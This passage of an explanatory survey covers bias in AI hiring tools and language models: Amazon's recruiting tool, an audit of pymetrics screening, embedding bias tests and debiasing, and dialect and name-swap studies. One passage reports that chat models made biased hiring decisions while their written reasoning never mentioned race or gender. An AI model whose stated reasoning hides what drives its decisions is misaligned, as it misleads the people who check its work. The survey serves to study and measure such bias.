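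Amazon's engineers met this problem in programs they had been building since 2014 to score job candidates from one to five stars, according to the Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). Most of the résumés came from men. The system penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges, according to *Amazon scraps gender-biased secret AI recruiting tool*, the Oman Observer's reprint of the Reuters story. Amazon made the programs neutral to those terms but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. One possible way was through verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which the technology favoured and which were more common on male engineers' résumés, according to an extract on the blog Super Punch (2018).

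Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Its recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. The account relies on anonymous sources and gives no error rates, so it illustrates how proxies for group membership can remain after explicit indicators are deleted, but it doesn't show how much those proxies affected applicants' chances.

### An audit of four million job applications

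Much better data exist for a different type of hiring tool. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by having them play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and planning ability. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants whose play scored above 0.5. Its label therefore measured resemblance to current employees rather than ability to do the job well. If an employer's past hiring was biased, the choice of employees could pass that bias to the model, even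 though the games contain no names, colleges or mentions of women's chess clubs.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics' researchers had also pooled the applications and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny.

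But nobody applies to all positions together. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the audit's researchers, explains the problem with the example of warehouse and finance jobs. Some invented numbers show how pooling can hide a disparity:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 210 of 300 = 70% | 60 of 100 = 60% |
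| Finance job | 30 of 100 = 30% | 150 of 300 = 50% |
| Both jobs | 240 of 400 = 60% | 210 of 400 = 52.5% |

The pooled figures seem to favour Black applicants, but for the finance job their recommendation rate is only 60% of the rate for white applicants. Pooling hides this because the warehouse job has a higher overall recommendation rate and attracts more Black applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore separately tested each position for which enough applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact when a position failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. They found it against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. These figures are corrected for the large differences that will appear by chance when hundreds of positions are tested. Without the correction, the share for Black applicants would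 be 17.6%.

The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (The 26% is a share of applications, though the Stanford summary gives it as a share of applicants.) If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-recommended group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed.

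The per-position test is the right one for a job applicant, and it fits US employment guidelines, which apply to each job. The choice of test matters in New York City, where a 2021 law requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to combine data from different positions and employers. A vendor following that example could report no bias even if many of its models fail the per-position test.

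### Rejected everywhere

When many employers use the same vendor, the same person may also be rejected repeatedly. Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, only about 3% would have been rejected by all four. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected by all ten.

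Some positions are more selective than others, so the simple 3% is only a rough comparison. The researchers also calculated a baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rates were still significantly higher. In another study, of 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, rejections were close to what independent decisions would produce. That study counted callbacks for entry-level jobs, so it is also an imperfect comparison.

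The likely reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application within 330 days. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and 42 of the models served more than one employer. A person who failed one model's screening was therefore more likely to fail the next.

But when pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models in a simulation, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. Applicants who applied only for jobs related to the ones they had originally sought would have needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

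Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates miss out whether employers share an algorithm or use different ones. They also argue that sharing an algorithm need not make the exclusion of a whole racial group more likely. The first point is a good reply to the claim that shared algorithms raise unemployment, but it doesn't help a person who is rejected ten times because of their results on one set of games.

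### What the audit leaves open

The audit shows that the recommendations were unequal, but it does not identify the cause. The models may have reproduced biased hiring through the employees used to train them. The game results may contain proxies for race. Some groups may have been scarce among the employees or in the database, or applicants from different groups may have differed in traits that matter for the job. The researchers had no independent measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they could not distinguish between these explanations or calculate true positive rates.

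The result is more puzzling because pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. An outside study funded by the company inspected seven models and found that they had been constrained to avoid adverse impact during training. The gap may have arisen because the people on whom the company checked its models differed from those who later applied. Repeating the training with different employees as positive examples, or with measured job performance as the label, would show how much of the gap comes from the labels. Training a second model to predict race from game results would show how strong the proxies are.

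Adverse impact alone does not prove that an employer broke the law, and the researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. They also did not see whom the employers hired, but with an average of 2,404 applications per position, employers probably reconsidered few rejected applicants. The findings come from one vendor's games. Tools that read résumés, including those built on language models, may behave differently.

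About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics collected it. The audit probably undercounts the affected people because it had to leave out positions where too few applicants had reported their race. A company can keep race and sex out of a model's inputs and still store them separately for testing. If it never collects them, the model can still discriminate through proxies, but nobody can measure that discrimination.

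## How stereotypes in text become numbers inside a model

A model can learn stereotypes from unlabelled text because ordinary writing contains the associations that writers share. Researchers first measured this in word embeddings, a simpler technology that preceded today's large language models. A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from the words that appear near that word in text.

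### Learning a word from its neighbours

Suppose a tiny collection of text has ten sentences about nurses. "Nurse" appears near "she" in eight and near "he" in two. In this simplified example, the vector for "she" stays at (1, 0), the vector for "he" stays at (0, 1), and the vector for "nurse" starts at (0, 0). Each time "nurse" appears near a pronoun, the program adds a tenth of that pronoun's vector to the vector for "nurse". After ten sentences, the vector for "nurse" is (0.8, 0.2).

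Real programs adjust all the vectors at once, learn from billions of words, and typically use about 300 numbers per word. GloVe, a widely used method, counts how often each pair of words appears close together and adjusts the vectors to fit those counts.

The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers. The length |u| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The vector for "nurse" has a length of 0.825, so its similarity is 0.8 / 0.825 = 0.97 to "she" and 0.2 / 0.825 = 0.24 to "he".

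Two words can also have similar vectors without appearing together. If "teacher" appears near "she" six times and near "he" four times, its vector is (0.6, 0.4). Its similarity to "nurse" is 0.94, although no sentence contains both words.

Embeddings are more informative than simple counts of word pairs because they reflect which neighbours words share. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that "male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse". Writers tend not to specify that a nurse is female because readers will assume it, so a simple count would make nursing look like a male job. In the embedding they studied, however, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

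### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure people's associations by timing how fast they sort words into categories. Someone who associates flowers with pleasant things sorts faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which replaces reaction times with cosine similarities.

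The test needs two sets of attribute words, such as female words A and male words B. The score of a single word w is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The table gives scores for four jobs in the toy text, with "she" as the only word in A and "he" as the only word in B.

| Word | Times near "she" | Times near "he" | Similarity to "she" | Similarity to "he" | Score |
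|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 8 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| teacher | 6 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| doctor | 5 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| engineer | 2 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.97 | −0.73 |

The test then compares two equally large sets of target words, here X (nurse and teacher) and Y (doctor and engineer):

effect size = (average score in X − average score in Y) / standard deviation of all the scores

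For the toy text this is (0.503 + 0.364) / 0.528 = 1.64. The largest possible value is 2.

A permutation test checks how easily chance could produce such a difference. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and counts the splits that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Four words allow six splits, and only the original split gives a difference this large. The p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is well above the usual limit of 0.05. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 possible splits, so the test can detect much weaker associations.

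### What the test found

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors that other researchers had trained on 840 billion words of web text. The vectors reproduced people's tendency to associate flowers, more than insects, with pleasant words. They also reproduced a racial bias in which European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. Three other results concerned gender.

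| Association | People tested | Effect size in people | Effect size in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with careers, women with family | 38,797 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Men with mathematics, women with arts | 28,108 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Men with science, women with arts | 83 | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The direction matches in every row, but the sizes are not comparable because one column reflects variation between people and the other variation between words. The value of 1.81 therefore does not mean that the embedding is more prejudiced than the public.

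The gender associations of words also closely matched real gender ratios. Across 50 occupations, a word's association with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of US workers in that job who were women. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with the share of people with that name who were women was 0.84.

These associations carried over into products. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate at the time turned two Turkish sentences with that pronoun into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Caliskan and colleagues found that a job's gender association in the embedding almost perfectly predicted which pronoun the translation would use.

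### How far to trust the test

WEAT results depend heavily on which words the researcher chooses. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that if each target set contains one word, the effect size is always 2 or −2. For example, if the two scores are 0.02 and 0.01, they differ by only 0.01, but the standard deviation is 0.005, so the effect size is 0.01 / 0.005 = 2. The paper also shows that a researcher can make an association statistically significant or insignificant by changing the attribute words. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) adds that many studies use short word lists and no neutral words for comparison.

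Word frequency can also distort the results, because it affects the position of a word's vector. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) found that racial bias in embeddings from different regions predicted racial animus there, but only because of how often the names appeared.

Training is partly random, so repeating it on the same text can also change the score. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) trained three embeddings with each of three methods and found that WEAT values differed between embeddings from the same method. This seems to be a smaller problem for common words. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021), most words had acceptably stable gender scores after retraining, though the paper advises caution with rare ones.

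The main findings of Caliskan and colleagues hold up fairly well against these objections. The researchers took their word lists from existing psychological studies, so they could not pick words to suit the embedding, and they found similar effects in a second embedding trained on Google News with a different method. The direction of the associations is more reliable than the exact effect sizes.

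### Recording a fact or endorsing a stereotype

If most nurses are women, an embedding that places "nurse" near "she" reflects a fact. Caliskan and colleagues call such a bias "veridical" and argue that people may need the information. A historian would use these associations to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did a job, but a program that judges job applicants should not use them.

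They therefore doubt that developers should remove bias from the embedding itself. What counts as prejudice varies between societies and changes over time. Removing associations also removes knowledge, and prejudice can return through proxies. They would prefer systems that keep the knowledge but follow explicit rules about when not to act on it, as people can.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had already argued for removing the bias, because using biased embeddings can make inequality worse. Suppose someone searches for a computer science student, and two students' web pages are identical except for the names John and Mary. If the embedding places "John" closer to programming terms, the search engine may rank his page higher. Women would then be harder to find, which could widen the gap reflected in the embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that the associations might be useful in special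 cases but recommend erring on the side of neutrality.

The defence that embeddings merely record facts can apply to occupations, but no fact about African American names makes them less pleasant. Text is also an unreliable record of how common things are. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* notes that people mention heads more often than kidneys, though kidneys are no rarer. Even for occupations, the correlation of 0.90 shows that the association with women rises with the share of women in the job, but not that the association has the right strength.

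Later systems can depart from the facts altogether. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested models on pictures of workers whose gender was unclear. One model's answer included the stereotype that florists are women, but its guess was still that the florist was a man.

Accurate statistics can still lead to unfair treatment of individuals. The share of women among engineers does not show whether a particular woman is a good engineer. Caliskan and colleagues are right that the same association can be useful in one task and harmful in another, but a developer who publishes an embedding for general use cannot know which tasks people will use it for.

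### Removing the gender direction

Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives the direction between them. In the Google News embedding, the direction from "woman" to "man" is similar to the direction from "queen" to "king", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" with arithmetic. The same method completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

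Such analogies can exaggerate the bias because the standard method does not let the program answer with a word from the question. For example, it can never complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor".

Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", to find a single direction that captured most of the difference between the pairs. They then removed it in two steps:

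1. For every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", subtract the part of its vector that lies along the gender direction, and rescale the vector to its original length.
2. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only in gender. "Babysit" is then equally close to both.

Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender. The researchers listed 218 such words by hand and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449.

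To test the result, they generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asked ten US crowd workers to judge each one. The share of analogies that at least half the workers called stereotypical fell from 19% to 6% after the change. Scores on standard tests of word meaning barely changed, which suggests that removing bias doesn't have to destroy useful information.

But *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that most of the gender information was still there. Adding a third number to the toy vectors, for how often each job appears near "caring", shows why. "Nurse" becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), "teacher" (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and "engineer" (0.2, 0.8, 0.1). Removing the direction from "he" to "she" changes the first two numbers to 0.5 for every job. Each job is now as close to "she" as to "he", but the third number still puts "nurse" closer to "teacher" than to "engineer".

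Gonen and Goldberg tested this on real embeddings. They used a program to sort the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters without any information about gender, and checked how well the clusters matched the words' original associations. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 gendered words and used it to predict the associations of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time in both tests. They examined the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues and one by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues that concentrates gender in a single number during training, so that users can discard that number.

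| Method | Clusters match gender, before | Clusters match gender, after | Classifier accuracy, before | Classifier accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

WEAT also still found significant associations between women's names and family, and between men's names and careers.

Some of the gender information that remained is ordinary meaning. The most female-associated words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which would be similar in any reasonable embedding. But the remaining information is a practical danger, because a hiring model trained on past decisions can learn to use it. Deleting sex from an applicant's file while leaving in the features that reveal it creates the same problem.

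### Groups inside current models

The associations measured in word embeddings still affect newer systems. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, collected 124 concepts with a gender stereotype, such as a cosmetics store, and confirmed that each had the expected association in GloVe vectors. They then tested nine language models released in 2024 and 2025. After a sentence in which someone walked past or encountered something associated with women, the models predicted that the person was female 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% after a neutral sentence. Averaged over all the concepts, the shift was 73% as large as when the person used the thing or took part in the activity.

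A word embedding gives "nurse" the same vector in every text. A modern language model instead calculates new vectors, called activations, for each word in each text and revises them through dozens of layers. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) explains that these vectors are spread unevenly across directions, which makes cosine similarity a less reliable measure of meaning. Researchers therefore often use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a group from the activations.

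Probes can find group information even when a text never states the group. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes on a small Llama model distinguished feminine from masculine writing styles with 98.8% accuracy, but predicted the gender of the name at the end of a message with only 71.7% accuracy. The study averaged the activations over the whole message, which dilutes the effect of one name more than that of a style running through the text, so the lower accuracy does not necessarily mean that names matter less to the model.

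A low probe score can also be misleading. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, calculate how a probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random pair from two groups correctly, falls when some texts contain no clue to the group. Suppose 30% of texts contain a clue and the probe reads every clue perfectly. Both texts in a pair have a clue 9% of the time, just one does 42% of the time, and neither does 49% of the time. The probe can rank the pair correctly unless neither text has a clue, when it must guess. Its AUC is therefore

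0.09 + 0.42 + 0.49 / 2 = 0.755

An auditor who saw only that number might conclude that the model represents the group weakly, when most of the texts contained nothing about the group.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, examined individual units in three language models and found information about race and ethnicity spread over many units and mixed with countries, languages, surnames and stereotypes. Changing selected units corrected many wrong guesses about patients' race but left other errors. They stress that representing race is not itself a fault. A model needs some representation of race to understand a sentence about segregation. The harm comes from using that representation where race is irrelevant.

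A model can represent race internally without race visibly affecting its decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Google's Gemma-3-12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The model approved the two groups at almost identical rates, 27.13% and 27.27%. But the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through the layers, then shrank sharply in the last one.

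To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they multiplied it and added it to the activations for approved applicants with white names. In some middle layers, multiplying by 40 turned almost all of the 32 approvals into denials. Subtracting the multiplied difference from the activations for denied applicants with Black names produced few approvals. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, so the result is not just due to changing a name. The experiment shows that the model could use race against an applicant, but it doesn't show that the model normally does, because the original difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations and no real application would cause a change 40 times as large.

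Removing a direction can work better in activations than the word-embedding results might suggest. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, averaged a model's activations over texts about each group and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling, this gave a direction u of length 1 for race and another for gender. At every layer, they then changed each activation vector v to

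v − (v · u − b) × u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. Every vector then has the same value, b, along that direction. In realistic hiring tests, where gaps in interview rates had reached 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, the change cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when only a college affiliation hinted at race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

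This is consistent with Gonen and Goldberg's finding, because they tested whether gender information remained, while Karvonen and Marks tested whether it still changed decisions. It also does not show that a model should always be blind to race. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) examined how Llama 3 models represent the words "black" and "white", which can mean races or colours. It found that safety training made the models less likely to represent the words as races, which increased their implicit bias. A model that does not recognise that a question involves race may not realise it should guard against a stereotype.

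## Stereotyped judgments by large language models

A manager can paste a cover letter into a chatbot and ask whether to interview the applicant. Nobody trained the chatbot on that employer's past decisions, so any bias in its answer must come from its general training. That training has two main stages, and the second can hide a stereotype learned in the first without removing it.

### From the next word to a verdict

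In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word of a text. For each possible word w, it calculates a number z_w and turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(w) = e^(z_w) / (sum of e^z over all words)

Training a language model raises the probability it assigns to the word the human writer used. If writers often give menial jobs to characters who speak a certain dialect, a model that predicts well will make menial jobs more probable after text in that dialect. When someone gives the model an application letter and asks "Should we interview this applicant?", it assigns some probability to "yes" and some to "no", and anything in the letter that shifts those probabilities affects the applicant.

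A model fresh from this stage can also produce slurs, so companies train it further on human ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a reward r that fits their choices:

chance that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

The company then trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original probabilities. If this worked perfectly, each answer's new probability would be proportional to

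old probability × e^(r/β)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Some invented numbers, with β set to 1, show what follows.

| Prompt | Two possible answers | Old ratio | Rewards | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are Black people like? | "lazy", "talented" | 2 to 1 | −4, 0 | 1 to 27 |
| What job does the writer of this message have? (The message is in African American English.) | "cleaner", "accountant" | 3 to 1 | 0, 0 | 3 to 1 |

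Any rater will object to the insult in the first row. But "cleaner" is an acceptable guess about one person, so raters have no reason to mark it down. The stereotype shows only when someone compares the guesses for many writers, and raters do not usually see them side by side.

The formula exaggerates how separate the two prompts are. A real model uses the same adjustable numbers for every prompt, so training on one can change its answers to another. The change may help or harm. In the Llama 3 models described earlier, for example, safety training did harm by weakening the representation of race and increasing implicit bias.

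### The same message in two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested for hidden associations in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners rate the same speaker in two dialects without knowing that it is one person. The researchers gave models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning, and asked what the writer was like. For each adjective they calculated

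association = average of log(P(adjective after the dialect version) / P(adjective after the standard version))

If an adjective has a probability of 2% after one version and 1% after the other, it contributes log 2, or 0.69. A value of zero means the dialect makes no difference.

The models were GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. They associated the dialect with adjectives such as "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid". When the researchers asked about Black people directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced much more favourable adjectives. The models also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a tweet, they convicted 68.7% of the dialect speakers and 62.1% of the others. In an imaginary murder case, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the dialect speakers and 22.8% of the others.

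The researchers also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The open stereotypes improved but the hidden ones did not, which is the pattern in the table above. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback.

The models had to choose a verdict based on a tweet, which no court would do, when a sensible answer would have been that the tweet proves nothing. The conviction rates therefore show that dialect can change a decision, but not how often it would in practice. It is also hard to distinguish prejudice about race from prejudice about class or education, because the standard version of a tweet can sound more educated as well as whiter.

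Newer work on other dialects supports this finding. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) describes a study in which language models associated different English dialects with different stereotypes. *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (Burke, 2025) reports that models attached stereotypes to dialect speakers in nearly all tests. *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026) reports that research on covert dialect bias won a best paper award at AIES 2026, a conference on AI and ethics.

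*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui et al., 2025) found that the models were more biased when the prompt named the writer as a dialect speaker than when the writer simply used the dialect. In the American study, by contrast, naming the group made the newest models more favourable. A likely reason for the difference is that raters and developers have paid much more attention to race in the United States than to regional speech in Germany, so nobody trained the models to be careful about German dialects.

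### Cautious answers and foreign phrasing

Language models can mark people down for hedging as well as for dialect. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote two versions of the answers to 100 interview questions, one direct and one with the same content plus hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps". Seven models, including Llama 70B, Phi-4 and Command R+, scored the answers on a five-point scale. The direct answers averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610, which is 20% lower. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 25.6%, but that is roughly how much higher the direct answers scored than the hedged ones. All seven models favoured the direct version and were more willing to advance the candidate who gave it.

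Kharchenko and colleagues present hedging as a proxy for gender because women hedge more than men. However, the interview study they cite found 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words for women and 20.3 for men, a much smaller difference than that between the two versions in the experiment. The experiment is good evidence that models penalise cautious speech, but the resulting gap between men and women is probably small. The penalty would matter more for groups whose speech differs more from the direct style.

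*Invisible Filters* (2025) compared real interview transcripts from 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers, with names and other identifying details removed. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which have since been superseded, consistently gave the Indian transcripts lower scores. The two groups gave different answers, so the gap could reflect the quality of the answers, the style of English, or both. Rewriting the Indian answers in British phrasing and scoring them again would separate the two.

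### Dividing words and tasks between people

A model that refuses to endorse a stereotype may still use it when it has to divide things between two people. Bai, Wang and colleagues built two tests on this idea in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). The first resembles the embedding test. The prompt gives a model two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a list of words about careers and home, and asks it to choose a name for each word. The score is

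bias = (share of Ben's words that are about careers) + (share of Julia's words that are about home) − 1

If Ben gets six career words and two home words and Julia gets the reverse, the score is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. An even division gives 0, and a fully stereotyped one gives 1.

In the second test, the model divides roles between two people, for example by deciding who should lead a workshop for managers and who should lead one on weddings. Bai and colleagues asked for choices between people because psychologists have found that such choices reveal implicit bias better than separate ratings do. Training on ratings has the same weakness, since each answer can look harmless on its own.

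Researchers tested eight models that companies had trained to behave acceptably, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 Chat, and found widespread bias across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4, for example, was more likely to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with white names for supervisory jobs. Companies have since replaced all eight models.

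If the prompt in these tests gives only names, any division of two roles is arbitrary. A model that chose at random would pass, but one that relied on even weak associations would fail. A real employer also has résumés, which could outweigh those associations. The tests are therefore better at detecting an association than at estimating how many people it would harm.

### Age and sex in invented résumés

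In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan studied what ChatGPT adds when a prompt omits details. They had it write tens of thousands of résumés for 54 occupations, using typical men's and women's names. The women it invented were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated more recently and had less experience. When ChatGPT scored résumés, it gave its highest ratings to older men.

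The same study found that online images and videos also show women as younger than men in the same occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. A model trained on such material would learn a false pattern, so its bias could not be defended as factually accurate.

Only the name varied when ChatGPT wrote a résumé, so the name must have caused the difference in age. The scoring result is harder to interpret because older applicants usually have more experience, which an employer may have good reason to value. It is suspicious, however, that age helped men more than women. The two effects could also combine if one chatbot plays down a woman's experience when drafting her résumé and another then scores her lower for it.

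### Swapping the name

Economists have long tested employers by sending out matching applications that differ only in the name. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,000 fictitious applications and found that employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about two percentage points less often than those with white names. Researchers can run the same test on a language model for much less money.

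*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) follows that study's design as closely as possible. It uses about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and four pairs of invented candidates for each, which makes 24,024 Black–white pairs. A sample this large can detect small gaps. If the model makes different decisions about the two candidates in 10% of the pairs, the standard error of the gap in success rates is roughly

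√(0.10 / 24,024) ≈ 0.002

or 0.2 percentage points. The true figure is probably a little higher, because pairs for the same advertisement are not independent.

The choice of names affects what such a test measures. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses first names shared mostly by people of one race (at least 90%, according to voter records and mortgage data). These names signal race clearly, but they may also suggest a social class or a generation, and many real applicants have names that reveal much less. Some tests add further clues, as in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), where one version of a sales assistant's résumé belongs to "Mr. Daniel Hill (he/him)". The title and pronouns make his gender explicit, but they also make the test less like an ordinary application. That study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which were well out of date when it appeared in November 2026.

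### Why the tests disagree about who benefits

Two name-swapping studies found bias in opposite directions. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models on more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions, according to Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*. The University of Washington, where the researchers worked, reports that the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models favoured Black and female candidates in every realistic hiring setting they tested.

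The 85% is the share of statistical tests, each covering many résumés, in which white names did significantly better. It is not the chance that a white applicant would beat an equally qualified Black applicant. In the tests for gender, men's names did significantly better in about 52% and women's in 11%, and the rest showed no significant difference. Karvonen and Marks measured gaps in interview rates instead, so the two studies' figures cannot be compared for size, but the difference in direction still needs an explanation.

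The kind of model is probably the most important difference. Wilson and Caliskan used embedding models, which turn an entire résumé or job description into a vector. The software ranks applicants by the cosine similarity between the two vectors, as in a search engine. If a name shifts the résumé's vector slightly away from the job description's, the applicant drops in the ranking. The model is never prompted to make a decision, so training it to avoid discriminatory answers has little opportunity to affect the result. The ranking also depended on the length of the résumés and how common the names were, which suggests that the text affects the ranking directly.

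Karvonen and Marks asked chat models whether to interview a candidate. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. Newer models from the same makers have since been released. All the models tested had received later training that discourages open prejudice. If raters in that training penalised any hint of hostility to Black applicants but seldom noticed undue generosity towards them, the training would push a model towards favouring Black applicants. This explanation fits the results, but neither study tested it.

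Training on ratings cannot be the whole explanation, because chat models have also favoured white names. When Bloomberg had GPT-3.5 rank matching résumés in 2024, those with distinctively Black names were the least likely to come top for a financial analyst's job. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) found that Claude 2 favoured women and non-white people in some hypothetical decisions but disfavoured people over 60. The direction of the bias can therefore change with the model, the group and perhaps the task. Ranking several people forces a comparison between them, as in the tests by Bai and colleagues, while a yes-or-no question does not.

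The gap also depends on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks removed it in the simple prompts of earlier studies by adding an instruction not to discriminate. It returned when they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the best candidates. The models' written reasoning did not mention race or gender, so a manager reading it would not have noticed the bias.

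To settle the question, researchers would need to test one model before and after its training on ratings, having each version rank the same résumés by similarity and, separately, make a decision about them. Until someone does this, neither "AI favours white applicants" nor "AI favours Black applicants" is a sound general claim. One model may do both. A chat model trained to be cautious about race might favour someone with a typically Black name, then rate the same person lower because the dialect in a cover letter triggers a stereotype that the training didn't correct.

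### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Because instructions proved unreliable, Karvonen and Marks used the internal edit described earlier. It gives every text the same value along the race and gender directions, so the model cannot use those directions to treat candidates differently, whatever the prompt contains. Setting that value to the midpoint between the groups, rather than to zero, keeps the activations close to those the model normally handles, which probably helps explain why its general abilities declined so little.

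The edit kept the gaps small in the realistic settings where the instructions had failed, so it is the better fix for a company that runs an open model. Customers of a closed model cannot use it because they don't have access to the activations. The edit also covers only the groups for which someone has calculated a direction, so an edit for race and gender may not reduce bias related to age, disability or accent. A direction calculated from names may also miss some of what a dialect conveys.

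The usual alternative is to have a person make the final decision. In another study from the University of Washington, 528 people chose between job candidates of different races, with or without suggestions from a simulated AI system. Their choices showed little bias without the suggestions, but mirrored the system's bias when they received them. A person who could decide fairly alone may therefore pass on the bias of a tool they are supposed to check.

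### Scoring a voice

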